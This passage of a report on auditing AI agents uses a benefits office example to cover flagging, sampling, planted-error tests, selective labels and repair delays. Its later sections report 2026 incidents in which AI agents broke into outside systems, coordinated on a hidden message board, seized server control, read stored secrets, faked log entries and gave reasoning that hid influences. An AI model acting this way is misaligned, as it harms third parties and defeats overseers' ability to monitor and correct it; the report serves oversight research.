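The share of correct flags also falls as the agent improves. If the agent made only 100 wrong decisions a year, the same reviewer would produce about 1,890 flags, and 3 percent of them would be right. A vendor can't promise what share of its flags will be right unless it knows how often the office's agent makes mistakes.

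Most automated reviewers produce a score, so the office can choose the score above which it flags a decision. With Advani's detector, flagging 5 percent of conversations caught 51 percent of the false successes, and 72 percent of the flags were right. Flagging 20 percent caught 89 percent of the false successes, but only 31 percent of the flags were right. The office could set a lower threshold for refusals than for grants, since a household loses more from a wrong refusal than the office loses from an extra hour of reading.

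Adding a filter involves a similar choice. Suppose a second program removes 90 percent of the false alarms but also 10 percent of the correct flags. Caseworkers then read about 680 claims instead of 2,370, and 73 percent of the flags they see are right. But they find 397 wrong decisions instead of 442, so 45 go uncorrected because of the filter. The office should have someone read a random sample of the discarded flags, or it won't know whether the filter removes 10 percent of the correct ones or half of them.

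### Estimating what review missed with a random sample

Flags can't show how many wrong decisions the automated reviewer missed. The office could confirm 442 errors without knowing whether those were nearly all of the wrong decisions or a small fraction. To find out, caseworkers have to read some unflagged decisions.

In the example, about 89,600 recorded decisions have no flag, and 368 of those are wrong. Suppose caseworkers read a random 1,000 of them, judge every case correctly, and find four errors. That suggests about 360 errors among all the unflagged decisions. Since the reviewer flagged 552 errors, its detection rate would be about 61 percent. Because this estimate is based on only four errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 38 and 85 percent. A larger sample would narrow the range.

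Random sampling can also support a claim about the agent's overall error rate, provided that the office draws the sample from all decisions, flagged or not. If a share *p* of decisions is wrong, the chance that *n* randomly chosen cases are all correct is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the error rate is 0.1 percent, the chance of finding no errors in 3,000 cases is about 5 percent. So if the office reads 3,000 cases and finds no errors, it can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 0.1 percent. The office can estimate the sample size it needs by dividing 3 by the error rate it wants to rule out.

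This assumes that caseworkers notice every error in the sample. If they catch only 80 percent of errors, an error rate of 0.1 percent will appear to be 0.08 percent, and the office needs 3 ÷ 0.0008 = 3,750 clean cases.

| Claim to support | Clean cases, if reviewers catch every error | Clean cases, if they catch 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1% wrong | 300 | 375 |
| Under 0.1% wrong | 3,000 | 3,750 |
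| Under 0.01% wrong | 30,000 | 37,500 |

At an hour per case, one person could do the checking needed to support the first claim in about two months. The second would take about two years. The third would require deciding more than a third of the year's cases again, so the office could not review a large enough random sample to settle it.

A larger sample doesn't help reviewers find errors they can't recognise. If the caseworkers misread a rule in the same way as the agent, they will pass every case the misreading affects. The calculation also works only if reviewers can tell from the file whether a decision was wrong, which isn't always possible when the outcome comes late or never.

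A good agent can also fail this test. If its true error rate is 0.05 percent, half the limit, the chance that 3,000 cases contain no errors is only 22 percent. With one error in the sample, the office could claim only that the rate is below about 0.16 percent. It could instead plan to sample about 4,750 cases and allow one error, which would support the same claim of under 0.1 percent. But it has to choose the plan beforehand, because adding cases after each bad result until the numbers looked acceptable would make the stated 95 percent confidence wrong.

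The 0.1 percent figure also applies only to the whole group from which the office drew the sample. About 900 of 3,000 randomly chosen claims would be refusals. If all 900 were correct, the office could say only that fewer than 0.33 percent of refusals were wrong. To lower that to 0.1 percent, it would have to read 3,000 refusals and find them all correct.

Errors that affect only a small group are even harder to find. Suppose the agent mishandles every claim from foster families, and there are 50 such claims a year. They make up only 0.05 percent of the office's decisions, and a sample of 3,000 has about a one in five chance of including none of them. The office should deliberately add cases from groups with unusual circumstances, and leave those extra cases out when it calculates the overall rate.

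### Testing the reviewers with planted errors

The 60 and 80 percent figures in the benefits example are invented. A real office could measure its own with a seeded test, by placing known errors in the material under review and counting how many the reviewers catch.

Pistillo and colleagues propose this as a measure for AI developers and point to two American precedents. The Transportation Security Administration projects fake images of weapons onto airport staff's X-ray screens and records how often they notice. Clinical laboratories must process test samples alongside samples from real patients, without being told the correct results, and face sanctions if they don't take part. Staff do both tests as part of their ordinary work.

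AI developers have begun to test their automated monitors this way. Apollo Research, where Pistillo and colleagues work, planted failures of varying severity in real records of agent activity to see what Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitors missed. Apollo runs such tests and so has an interest in recommending them, but its argument for extending them to people is sound. As of November 2026, Pistillo and colleagues knew of no comparable published test of the people who review what the monitors flag.

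The benefits office could start with closed claims for which caseworkers have already established the correct decision. The test team changes one detail, such as the household size in the calculation, and sends the result through the system as a new claim, with a hidden mark that prevents any letter or payment from going out. In a year, the team might plant 200 errors, of which the automated reviewer flags 120 and caseworkers confirm 96. The reviewer's detection rate would then be 60 percent, caseworkers would have confirmed 80 percent of its correct flags, and the two together would have caught 48 percent of the errors. With a sample this size, the true combined rate probably lies between 41 and 55 percent. The team should also send through some unaltered claims to measure false alarms.

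If the team put the planted errors straight into the caseworkers' reading queue, it would test only the caseworkers. Pistillo and colleagues suggest spreading planted flaws across all of an agent's activity and counting those that neither the monitors nor the people catch. The count then includes errors that were never recorded or monitored. In the benefits example, 92 percent of decisions leave a record, so the share caught would fall from 48 to about 44 percent.

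Regular tests would also show when the review process has broken down. Suppose caseworkers' files include four planted errors a week, or about 200 a year, and the automated reviewer normally flags 60 percent of them. The chance that it flags none in a given week is under 3 percent, so a week with no planted errors flagged would be a good reason to check whether flags are still reaching the caseworkers. Similar tests on Anthropic's feedback platforms could have exposed the missing flags within weeks instead of eleven months.

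Seeded tests may make review look more effective than it is. Pistillo and colleagues note that people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test. A caseworker who has heard that this week's batch contains planted errors will read more carefully, and an AI reviewer may recognise an artificial claim from a detail such as a nonexistent address. The office can reduce this problem by using realistic cases and spreading them through the year. Dai and colleagues refined their altered records until a model could barely tell them from the originals.

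The test team can plant only errors it has thought of, and this problem is harder to fix. Suppose reviewers catch 90 percent of arithmetic mistakes but only 30 percent of missing household members. A test with equal numbers of both gives a detection rate of 60 percent. If four out of five real errors are missing household members, the true rate is 42 percent, and the office would find about 309 wrong decisions a year instead of 442. If real errors were mostly arithmetic, the test would understate detection instead.

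The office can use appeals, complaints and random samples to learn which errors its agent makes, and adjust the mix of planted errors to match.

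## Judge decisions whose outcomes are late or never seen

Unlike a test team that has planted an error, an office checking a real claim doesn't already know the right answer. Even a complete and accurate record won't establish it, so the office needs a way to judge whether the decision was correct. It can look at what happened later, have an expert decide the claim again, or count successful appeals.

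### What each yardstick measures

*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) points out that a good outcome is not the same as a good decision, because the outcome also depends on events outside the decision-maker's control. Later outcomes can therefore mislead a reviewer, even though they seem the most objective evidence. Suppose a caseworker grants a claim on the strength of three genuine payslips, and the claimant's pay doubles a month later. If the year's tax figures then show that the household earned over the limit, the grant looks wrong, but the caseworker decided correctly. Outcomes can also take a long time to appear. Rao and colleagues count this among the barriers to monitoring deployed systems, since the correct answers often arrive late, cost a lot or never arrive.

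Having a caseworker decide the claim again takes about an hour and works for both grants and refusals, as long as the caseworker doesn't see the agent's answer first. But this only measures whether experts agree with the agent, and experts don't always agree with each other. When Sun and colleagues had people check the answer keys for their tests of AI monitors, the double review ended in agreement on 93 of 100 programming sessions and 468 of 500 code changes. If caseworkers disagreed about 7 percent of claims, one caseworker's opinion could hardly show that fewer than 1 percent of decisions were wrong. The office should have two caseworkers decide each sampled claim separately and a third settle any disagreements.

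An appeal puts the claim before an independent judge, often with facts the office never had. The ruling is therefore good evidence of what the household was entitled to, but poor evidence of whether the agent handled the file correctly. Appeals also test only the decisions that someone contests.

| Yardstick | What it tests | Decisions it reaches | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later outcome | Whether events bore the decision out | Mostly grants | Late, and partly luck |
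| Fresh decision by caseworkers | Whether experts with the same file agree | Any decision with a file | Experts may disagree, or share the agent's mistake |
| Appeal | Whether the decision survives argument and new evidence | Contested refusals | Few people appeal |

### When a refusal hides the outcome

The office learns later outcomes mostly for grants, because it keeps in touch with the households it pays. Those households report changes in income and file annual statements, some of which show that a grant was wrong. A refused household has no reason to send the office anything more.

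The selective-labels problem arises when an earlier decision determines which cases have a known outcome, or label. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains it with bail, the example that Lakkaraju and colleagues used when they formalised the problem in 2017. The court finds out whether a released defendant fails to appear or commits another crime, but nobody finds out what a detained defendant would have done if released. Researchers who test a risk score only on released defendants are therefore testing it on people whom judges already thought fairly safe. The 2025 paper also describes credit models whose results on approved applicants gave a misleading picture of their accuracy and fairness for everyone who applied.

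Medicine has a closely related problem called verification bias. Estimates of diagnostic accuracy can be biased when only some patients get the test that settles the diagnosis, according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a study of predicting heart attacks and related conditions.

At the benefits office, the problem could even make a worse agent look better. Suppose that 1 percent of the agent's 70,000 grants turn out to be wrong, and that 3,000 of its 30,000 refusals are wrong without anyone knowing. The vendor then makes the agent stricter, and it refuses another 2,000 doubtful claims, 1,600 of them from households entitled to the money.

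| Agent | Wrong grants | Wrong refusals | Accuracy on grants | Accuracy on all decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 700 of 70,000 | 3,000 of 30,000 | 99.0% | 96.3% |
| Stricter | 300 of 68,000 | 4,600 of 32,000 | 99.6% | 95.1% |

The office sees figures only for grants, and those figures improve. If the vendor trains the next version on those outcomes, the training data will include no households that the agent wrongly refused. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) models this loop, in which a model scores applicants and accepts those above a threshold, and outcomes are seen only for those accepted. The paper treats learning from the accepted group alone as the naive solution.

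The office can recover some missing outcomes but not others. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes outcomes that exist for everyone but stay hidden from outcomes that arise only after acceptance. Entitlement is the first kind, so a caseworker can establish it for a refused household by deciding the claim again. But nobody can tell from the file whether the money would have kept the family in its home, because the office never paid.

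The office might want to compare the agent with the caseworkers it would replace, but the files may not include everything the caseworkers saw. For example, a caseworker may have refused a claim because the payslips looked forged, without recording the reason. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only a range of possible results for such cases unless further assumptions are made. To get a single figure, the analyst has to assume that accepted and refused people with the same records would have had similar outcomes, and that every kind of applicant had some chance of acceptance. The second assumption fails wherever a rule excludes a whole group.

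### Expert guesses in place of outcomes

*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a test on known outcomes can miss. It used records of 2,497 patients who were unresponsive after cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them, doctors limited life support or another fatal event occurred before anyone could see whether the patient would recover. Three to five experts reviewed each of these cases and estimated the patient's chance of recovery had treatment continued.

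The researchers then compared several prediction models. One learned only from the 1,068 patients with known outcomes, while another also learned from the experts' estimates and weighted them heavily. On the patients with known outcomes, the two models were almost equally good at ranking who would recover, with AUROC scores of 0.882 and 0.884. For the other patients, the first model's predictions differed from the experts' average estimate by a mean of 41 percentage points, and the second model's by only 5. A hospital that compared only the AUROC scores would have missed this difference.

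The second model still did worse on the known outcomes. Its Brier score, the average squared error of its probabilities, was 0.407, compared with 0.116 for the first model. Lower is better, and giving every patient a 50 percent chance would score 0.25. The second model matched the experts partly by giving low probabilities to nearly everyone, including people who recovered. The experts could also be wrong, and they may share the pessimism that led doctors to withdraw treatment. Shen and colleagues therefore report known outcomes and expert estimates separately.

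The benefits office should do the same with grants and refusals. Its task is easier than the experts' because it can usually check income and household size.

### What 200 successful appeals can show

Suppose claimants appeal 600 of the 30,000 refusals, and 200 of those appeals succeed. If the tribunal was right each time, the agent wrongly refused at least 200 households.

The office could report an error rate of 0.7 percent, but that assumes all 29,400 refusals without an appeal were correct. It could instead apply the one-third success rate of appeals to every refusal and estimate 10,000 wrong refusals, but that assumes households that didn't appeal had cases as strong as those that did. People with good grounds are probably more likely to appeal, which suggests a number nearer 200. But people who don't understand the letter, or who are ill or exhausted, may not appeal even if they have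 good grounds. The 600 appeals are consistent with any number of wrong refusals from 200 to 10,000, and even with more.

To narrow this down, caseworkers can re-decide a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed. If they review 500 and find 15 wrong, about 880 of the 29,400 are probably wrong. Adding the 200 successful appeals gives about 1,080 wrong refusals, with a plausible range of roughly 700 to 1,640. Appeals would have corrected fewer than one in five of these. The review would take about 500 hours, or 1,000 with two caseworkers per claim.

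The number of appeals is also a poor measure of whether the agent's decisions are getting better or worse. If appeals fell from 600 to 300 the following year, the agent might have improved, or the office might have moved the paragraph about appeal rights to the back of the letter.

### Michigan's fraud findings, decided again

Michigan is an example of what an agency can find when it re-examines decisions that nobody appealed. In October 2013 the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using MiDAS, a $47 million claims system, to identify fraud and assess penalties. MiDAS decided many cases without any staff involvement. The agency stopped this in August 2015 and later decided the cases again. The reviews are useful for comparing ways of judging decisions, though the error rate is weak evidence about today's AI agents because MiDAS was a conventional claims program.

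| Who looked again | Cases | Fraud findings not upheld |
|---|---|---|
| Judges, on appeal | Fraud appeals covered by the state audit | 92% |
| Agency, first review | 22,427 decided by computer alone | 93% |
| Agency, full review | 40,195 without an appeal, decided by computer alone | 85% |
| Agency, full review | 22,589 without an appeal, with staff involved | 44% |

The appeals figure comes from the audit described in FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). It includes cases that judges dismissed, modified or sent back, so it isn't a pure error rate. Associated Press (2017) gives the size of the first review, and the last two rows come from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

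Appeals had resolved only 4,955 of the fraud cases, about 7 percent of the total, yet many of the remaining findings were wrong. WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) reports about 44,000 reversals. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) gives one reason for the small number of appeals. The state auditor found that in 2014 the agency had not properly notified people of the accusations, so they could not appeal in time.

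In Michigan, then, using the error rate found in appeals to estimate the rate among cases that weren't appealed would have been roughly right where the computer had decided alone, but much too high where staff had been involved. The benefits office therefore can't infer that 10,000 of its own refusals are wrong, but it also can't treat the lack of an appeal as agreement with the decision.

The Michigan figures also depend on what counts as an error. The agency states that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. An audit of the same files that checked only whether the agency had overpaid someone would therefore have found a much lower error rate.

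The interim report *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives the reasons for 6,872 reversals among the cases with staff involvement. In 72 percent, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter. Someone who earned $6,000 in January and February, lost the job and claimed benefits in March would appear to have earned about $460 in every week of the quarter, including the weeks of the claim. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this method. A caseworker trained to use it would have confirmed the computer's findings, so having staff decide the cases again would not have caught the error until someone questioned the method.

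In another 15 percent of the reversals, the agency reached the claimant and got new information, and in 7.5 percent it had received the information after the original decision. Whether these count as errors depends on the claim the office wants to test. The original decisions were wrong about what the household was owed, but the agency may have correctly handled the facts then on file. It could perhaps have asked for the missing facts sooner. The benefits office should decide how to count these cases before anyone reads the sample.

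The headline of Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), based on the first review, said that 93 percent of the state's fraud findings were wrong. That figure covered the computer-only cases the agency had reviewed by then, but the article puts the total number of flagged cases at 53,633. The full review reversed 70 percent. The agency did both reviews itself, and an outside body might have reversed more or fewer.

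### The sepsis model and the definition of a correct answer

The Epic Sepsis Model, part of hospital software from the US company Epic, alerts staff to patients who may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on the records of 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, between December 2018 and October 2019.

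Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. The model missed 1,709 of them, or 67 percent, even though it raised alerts in 18 percent of all stays, according to NHLBI, the US heart, lung and blood institute. That is roughly 6,900 stays with an alert, of which 843 involved sepsis. The trade publication Fierce Healthcare reports an AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's documentation.

Much of the dispute was about how to define sepsis. Wong and colleagues used diagnostic criteria from US public health and Medicare authorities, while Epic's definition relied on treatment and billing data. University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that one of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that he considered billing codes alone too imprecise to be clinically meaningful.

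Billing codes also have the selective-labels problem. A hospital bills for treating sepsis once its staff have recognised it. If nobody recognises a case, a test based on billing codes may count the patient as free of sepsis and not penalise the model for missing it too. These are the patients an alert could help most. Fierce Healthcare quotes the study as finding that the model identified only 7 percent of the sepsis patients whom clinicians had missed.

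A vendor could measure the accuracy of benefits decisions the same way. If it counts a refusal as wrong only when a tribunal reverses it, 200 reversals in 30,000 refusals give an accuracy of 99.3 percent. For any accuracy figure, the office should ask what counts as an error and which cases are left out.

One institution's results may not apply elsewhere. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that scores in outside tests of Epic's first sepsis model ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

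### Drift and new versions

Even a good test's results can become unreliable when the cases or the model change, which is called drift. Suppose the agent wrongly decides 0.5 percent of claims from employees and 10 percent of claims from self-employed people. If 5 percent of claimants are self-employed, its overall error rate is about 1 percent. If a new delivery company moves into the area and the self-employed share rises to 15 percent, the error rate almost doubles to 1.9 percent, even though nobody has changed the agent.

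The agent's decisions can also change the claims it receives. Once advisers learn which wording leads to a grant, more applicants will use it, and earlier results will no longer describe the new claims.

The office can watch for changes in the cases without waiting for outcomes, by comparing each month's household types, incomes and refusal rates with those in the last tested sample. This comparison shows when to test again, but not whether the agent has become worse. Rao and colleagues report that practitioners also need a baseline and a threshold at which a deviation triggers a review, both of which an office will lack if it starts measuring only after a scandal.

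New versions are a more abrupt kind of drift. Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops described vendors' rapid releases as hard to keep up with. Rapid releases are a particular problem when outcomes come late. If appeals take six months and the vendor updates the agent every two months, a successful appeal in September concerns a decision made by a version that the office stopped using months earlier. The office needs the version number in each decision's record to tell which version made the decision.

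The sepsis model shows how a new version can make a comparison invalid. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, version 1 used one fixed formula. Version 2, released in November 2022, is a different type of model, trained on each hospital's own data with a newer definition of sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested version 2 on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems and found scores between 0.82 and 0.92.

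Some of the large apparent improvement over 0.63 is probably real, but the hospitals, the type of model and the definition used in training all changed, and these figures don't show how much each change contributed. Each hospital also trains its own copy, so "version 2" isn't a single model. The study found large differences between institutions, many alerts but few correct ones, and a heavy burden on staff. It recommends that every hospital run its own test.

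The benefits office could compare versions fairly by running both on the same closed claims, for which caseworkers have established the right answer, with letters and payments switched off. It should compare the results case by case, because a version with fewer errors overall can still make new ones. Suppose the old version gets 5 of 500 claims wrong, the new one gets 4 wrong, and only one claim is on both lists. The new version has corrected four errors and made three new ones, which may reveal a type of household that it handles badly. The office should add recent claims to the set from time to time and keep the set from the vendor, who could otherwise tune the agent to it.

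### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. A reviewer could read this text to judge why an agent refused a claim without waiting for the outcome, but only if the text is faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually led to the decision.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, monitored Astra, OpenAI's latest flagship model, and answered questions about what it had done. The monitor saw only Astra's reasoning in some runs, only its actions and final answers in others, and everything in the rest. In one type of test, OpenAI changed something in the task, for example by adding a hint, and asked the monitor whether the change had influenced Astra's answer. OpenAI could check the monitor's response because it knew how Astra answered with and without the change.

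Monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions. But Astra's reasoning was less informative than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because Astra wrote less, and sometimes almost nothing. When it wrote at greater length, most of the difference disappeared.

In two of the tests it did not. In one of them, a set of health questions, the change shifted Astra's answers, but the reasoning gave a rationale that seemed unrelated to it, so a reviewer would have found a sensible explanation that left out the actual influence. Astra's final answers to these questions mentioned the influence more often than its predecessor's did. In a set of programming tasks that could not be solved honestly, Astra often described a workaround as ordinary code cleanup, while its predecessor more openly called it bypassing the rule. OpenAI says this isn't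 necessarily deliberate concealment.

OpenAI ran these tests on its own model, and they don't cover benefit claims or other companies' models. Still, a developer has little reason to exaggerate such a result. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought. The trend may also continue. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried about looped Transformers, a design technique in Astra. They mainly feared that other companies would take the technique further and build models whose reasoning people can't read at all.

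The benefits office could run a similar test on its own agent. It could take 200 closed claims that the agent granted and add to each a note from a former caseworker saying "probably over the limit", which the rules don't allow the agent to consider. Suppose 20 grants become refusals, and the reasoning mentions the note in 8 of them. In the other 12, a reviewer who relied on the reasoning would not learn about the note. The agent may answer differently on identical claims, so the office should also run the unaltered claims several times and count how many grants change without the note.

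So the office should use the agent's reasoning to find decisions that need checking. If the agent writes that it guessed the household size, a caseworker should reopen the claim. Reasoning that looks fine is weak evidence that the decision was right, because even faithful reasoning can describe a mistake. For claim 48213, the agent might have written that it refused the claim because the income was above the limit for a household of three. That would have been its real reason, but the household had four people.

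## Measure the time from a harmful action to its remedy

When a caseworker discovers that the agent left a child out of claim 48213, the household still has to wait for its money. It may have borrowed to cover the rent after three weeks and lost its home after eight months. The office therefore needs to know how many errors it finds and how long it takes to correct them.

Pistillo and colleagues propose that AI companies measure the time to remedy as the sum of three delays: from an agent's action to the monitor's flag, from the flag to a person's review, and from the review to a remedy. Suppose the benefits agent wrongly refuses a claim on 3 March. The automated reviewer flags it on 17 March, a caseworker opens the file on 12 May, and the household receives the money it was owed on 2 June. The delays are 14, 56 and 21 days, or 91 in all. An automated reviewer that flagged the claim within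 a day would save 13 days, while having enough caseworkers to open every flagged file within a week would save 49. If the office knew only the total, it couldn't tell which improvement to pay for.

The office should measure the time until the household has the money. If it measured only until the caseworker marked the file "error confirmed", it would leave out the last 21 days.

### Delays in the 2026 incidents

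Agents from several AI companies broke into or misused outside systems in 2026. The reports on these incidents say how long some of the delays lasted. Dashes mark missing information.

| Incident | Who noticed first | Action to flag | Flag to review | Review to remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent reaches an outside chatbot, September | OpenAI's monitor | 15 minutes | 3 minutes | 2.5 hours, until OpenAI stopped the run |
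| OpenAI agents take control of an internal server, 26 June | OpenAI's security software | At most 28 hours | – | 8 days from the flag, until OpenAI took the server offline |
| Attack on Hugging Face from 11 July, at Hugging Face | Hugging Face's monitoring | Under 3 days | Within the same 3 days | Within the same 3 days, when Hugging Face cut off access |
| The same attack, at OpenAI | Hugging Face | 8 days, and the flag concerned other activity | – | 5.5 hours from the flag, until OpenAI began stopping runs |
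| OpenAI agent accesses Australia's Medicare portal, 18 June | – | 84 days, until the government heard of it on 10 September | – | – |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations, from April | Anthropic, searching old transcripts | About 3 months for the earliest | – | – |

In the September incident, which Pistillo and colleagues cite from OpenAI's report, it took 18 minutes for the monitor to flag the run and a person to begin reviewing the flag. Nearly 90 percent of the total delay came after that, so a faster monitor would hardly have helped. A month earlier, OpenAI had published a rule that staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a most-severe alert is false. Stopping this run took five times as long as those 30 minutes, although OpenAI may not have classed the alert as most severe, or may have restricted the agent before ending the run.

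By contrast, OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team noticed around 26 May that an agent was using an improvised message board and that agents had reached the internet without permission. On 27 June, security software raised an alert. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test, and the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had administrator control of a server that supplied them with software. The responders took the server offline and rebuilt it, but the leaders responsible for incident response didn't realise how much the agents were communicating with each other. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again a few minutes after midnight on 8 July.

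If OpenAI had measured only the time from action to review, its response on 27 June would have counted as a success. The software raised an alert, and people investigated and found the right test, but they decided not to stop it. The July repair also looked finished, but it lasted about two days. A remedy should count as complete only once the office has checked that the fault has not come back.

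Agents first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face on Saturday 11 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that its AI-assisted monitoring flagged the intrusion, though it doesn't say exactly when. The company published its account on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

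OpenAI's own alert about agents attacking its systems came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, and created a new administrator account. On 20 July the two companies worked out that they were probably investigating the same incident, because both had found the same stolen credentials and the same outside account.

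OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate may be right, but OpenAI made it after studying this attack, so it is weaker evidence of how quickly the monitoring would catch an unfamiliar one. And an earlier alert would have helped only if the person who received it had stopped the test.

People outside the company can't protect themselves until someone tells them. In the Medicare case, that took 12 weeks. OpenAI also stayed quiet about the German wiki that its agents used as a message board. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), it acknowledged this the day after outside researchers reported finding roughly 17,000 posts there. It also promised a framework for reporting such behaviour. The benefits office's remedy should include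 telling the household about the error, since a family that knows its money is coming may be able to persuade a landlord to wait.

The table can't show a typical delay, because companies choose which times to publish and undiscovered incidents have no delay to report yet. A table compiled in June 2026, for example, would have left out Anthropic's April breach. The benefits office can't time real errors it hasn't found either, so it should also time the planted ones. It knows when each of those entered the system, and it can count how many remain unfound after a month.

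### What outsiders could reconstruct from the logs

Part of the delay is the time it takes to work out what happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is a good test of how well logs let investigators do this. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI with access to about 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long.

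From these, the investigators reconstructed the order of the main events and, to a large extent, who had assigned work to whom. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Of 533 agents already on the board when the attack began, more than 90 percent soon joined in. The investigators also concluded that the agents' main motive was to find out how their test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. They based this on the transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. Hugging Face could hardly have reached the same conclusion from a list of actions.

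Several things stayed uncertain:

- The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. METR estimated those and checked its method against 20 exact times from OpenAI.
- Some activity was missing, partly because resets had erased it. METR traced 100 randomly chosen messages back to the transcripts and concluded that it had a bit over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board.
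- In at least 96 transcripts, agents had faked entries, so that the record showed one command while the system ran another. All the fakes METR found were small, obvious tests, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones.
- OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access. METR thinks it unlikely that they altered the messages, but can't exclude it.
- Many agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and METR doesn't know why.

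The choice of records also affected the findings. METR first worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI later provided a much broader set, and METR substantially revised its report. An auditor who had stopped after the first set would have had a poorer account of the incident, even though the records were accurate.

Three people could not read all this in six days, so they used AI agents for most of the analysis, at a cost of about $400,000 in computing credits. METR found that these agents were often unreliable. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported differences between two datasets that didn't exist. The agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One summarised an agent's deceptive use of stolen credentials without making clear that it was deceptive.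 The analysis model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it sometimes misled them on purpose.

The times for OpenAI in the table come from the company's own account. Outsiders have checked much of what the agents did, but METR did not examine how OpenAI detected the attack or responded to it.

Hugging Face also used AI to analyse the attack, and says this took hours rather than the usual days. It began with commercial models, but their safety filters could not distinguish investigators from attackers and blocked the attack data. It then switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own computers. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The company recovered these actions from the agent's logs and matched them with its own logs.

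Finding out why agents behaved as they did takes longer. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full investigation, including the causes in training, could take weeks or months. The benefits office shouldn't wait that long to pay a household. It can correct the claim using the application form and the register's response, and investigate the agent separately. It can shorten the investigation by arranging access to the vendor's logs, and testing its analysis tools on them, before anything goes wrong.

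### Which harms the office can still undo

Suppose the agent makes two mistakes on the same morning. It stops one claimant's monthly payment of 600, and it sends another claimant's medical file to her landlord. The office discovers both mistakes ten weeks later.

The office can pay the first claimant everything it owes, with interest. If she had savings, she may end up about as well off as if the mistake had never happened. The office can apologise to the second claimant, pay compensation and ask the landlord to delete the file, but the landlord has already read it. Even discovering the mistake after 15 minutes might have been too late.

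Late detection still has some use in the second case, because the office can warn the claimant and stop the same fault from sending out other people's files. But review can't undo the disclosure, so it doesn't justify letting the agent send medical files on its own. For actions like this, the check has to come before the action takes effect.

The attack on Hugging Face caused both kinds of harm. The company could make the stolen credentials useless by revoking them. But agents had also downloaded four private collections of its code, and revoking the credentials couldn't undo that.

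Many harms start out reversible and become permanent. A delayed payment is a nuisance in the first week, a missed rent payment in the fourth and perhaps an eviction in the eighth month. The office can estimate a repair window for each kind of action, meaning the time within which a remedy leaves the person about as well off as before. Review can put the error right only if all three delays together fit inside that window. Here are some invented windows:

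| Agent's mistake | Repair window | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Underpays a household with savings | 3 months | The savings run out |
| Refuses a household without savings | 3 weeks | The rent is due |
| Pays the wrong bank account | 1 day | The recipient withdraws the money |
| Sends a medical file to an outsider | None, or minutes | The recipient opens it |

The 91-day correction in the first example would barely fit within the longest of these windows. If the office cut the correction time to two weeks, it could repair the first two mistakes through review, but not the others.

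An average delay can hide the most harmful cases. If the office corrects nine wrong refusals in one day each and a tenth after 200 days, the average is about 21 days. That matches the three-week window, but the household that waited 200 days may have lost its home. The office should instead report the share of errors it corrected within the window, and include errors it has found but not yet corrected in the total.

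### How long a backlog takes to clear

Monitors can produce flags much faster than people can read them. At Anthropic, people read about 50 flagged transcripts a week. Pistillo and colleagues point out that if an incident produced 5,000 flags, a team working at that rate would need 100 weeks to read them. They concede that staff could speed up in an emergency, but it isn't clear that this would be enough.

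This calculation assumes that no new flags arrive. With new flags, the time is:

weeks to clear = backlog ÷ (flags read per week − new flags per week)

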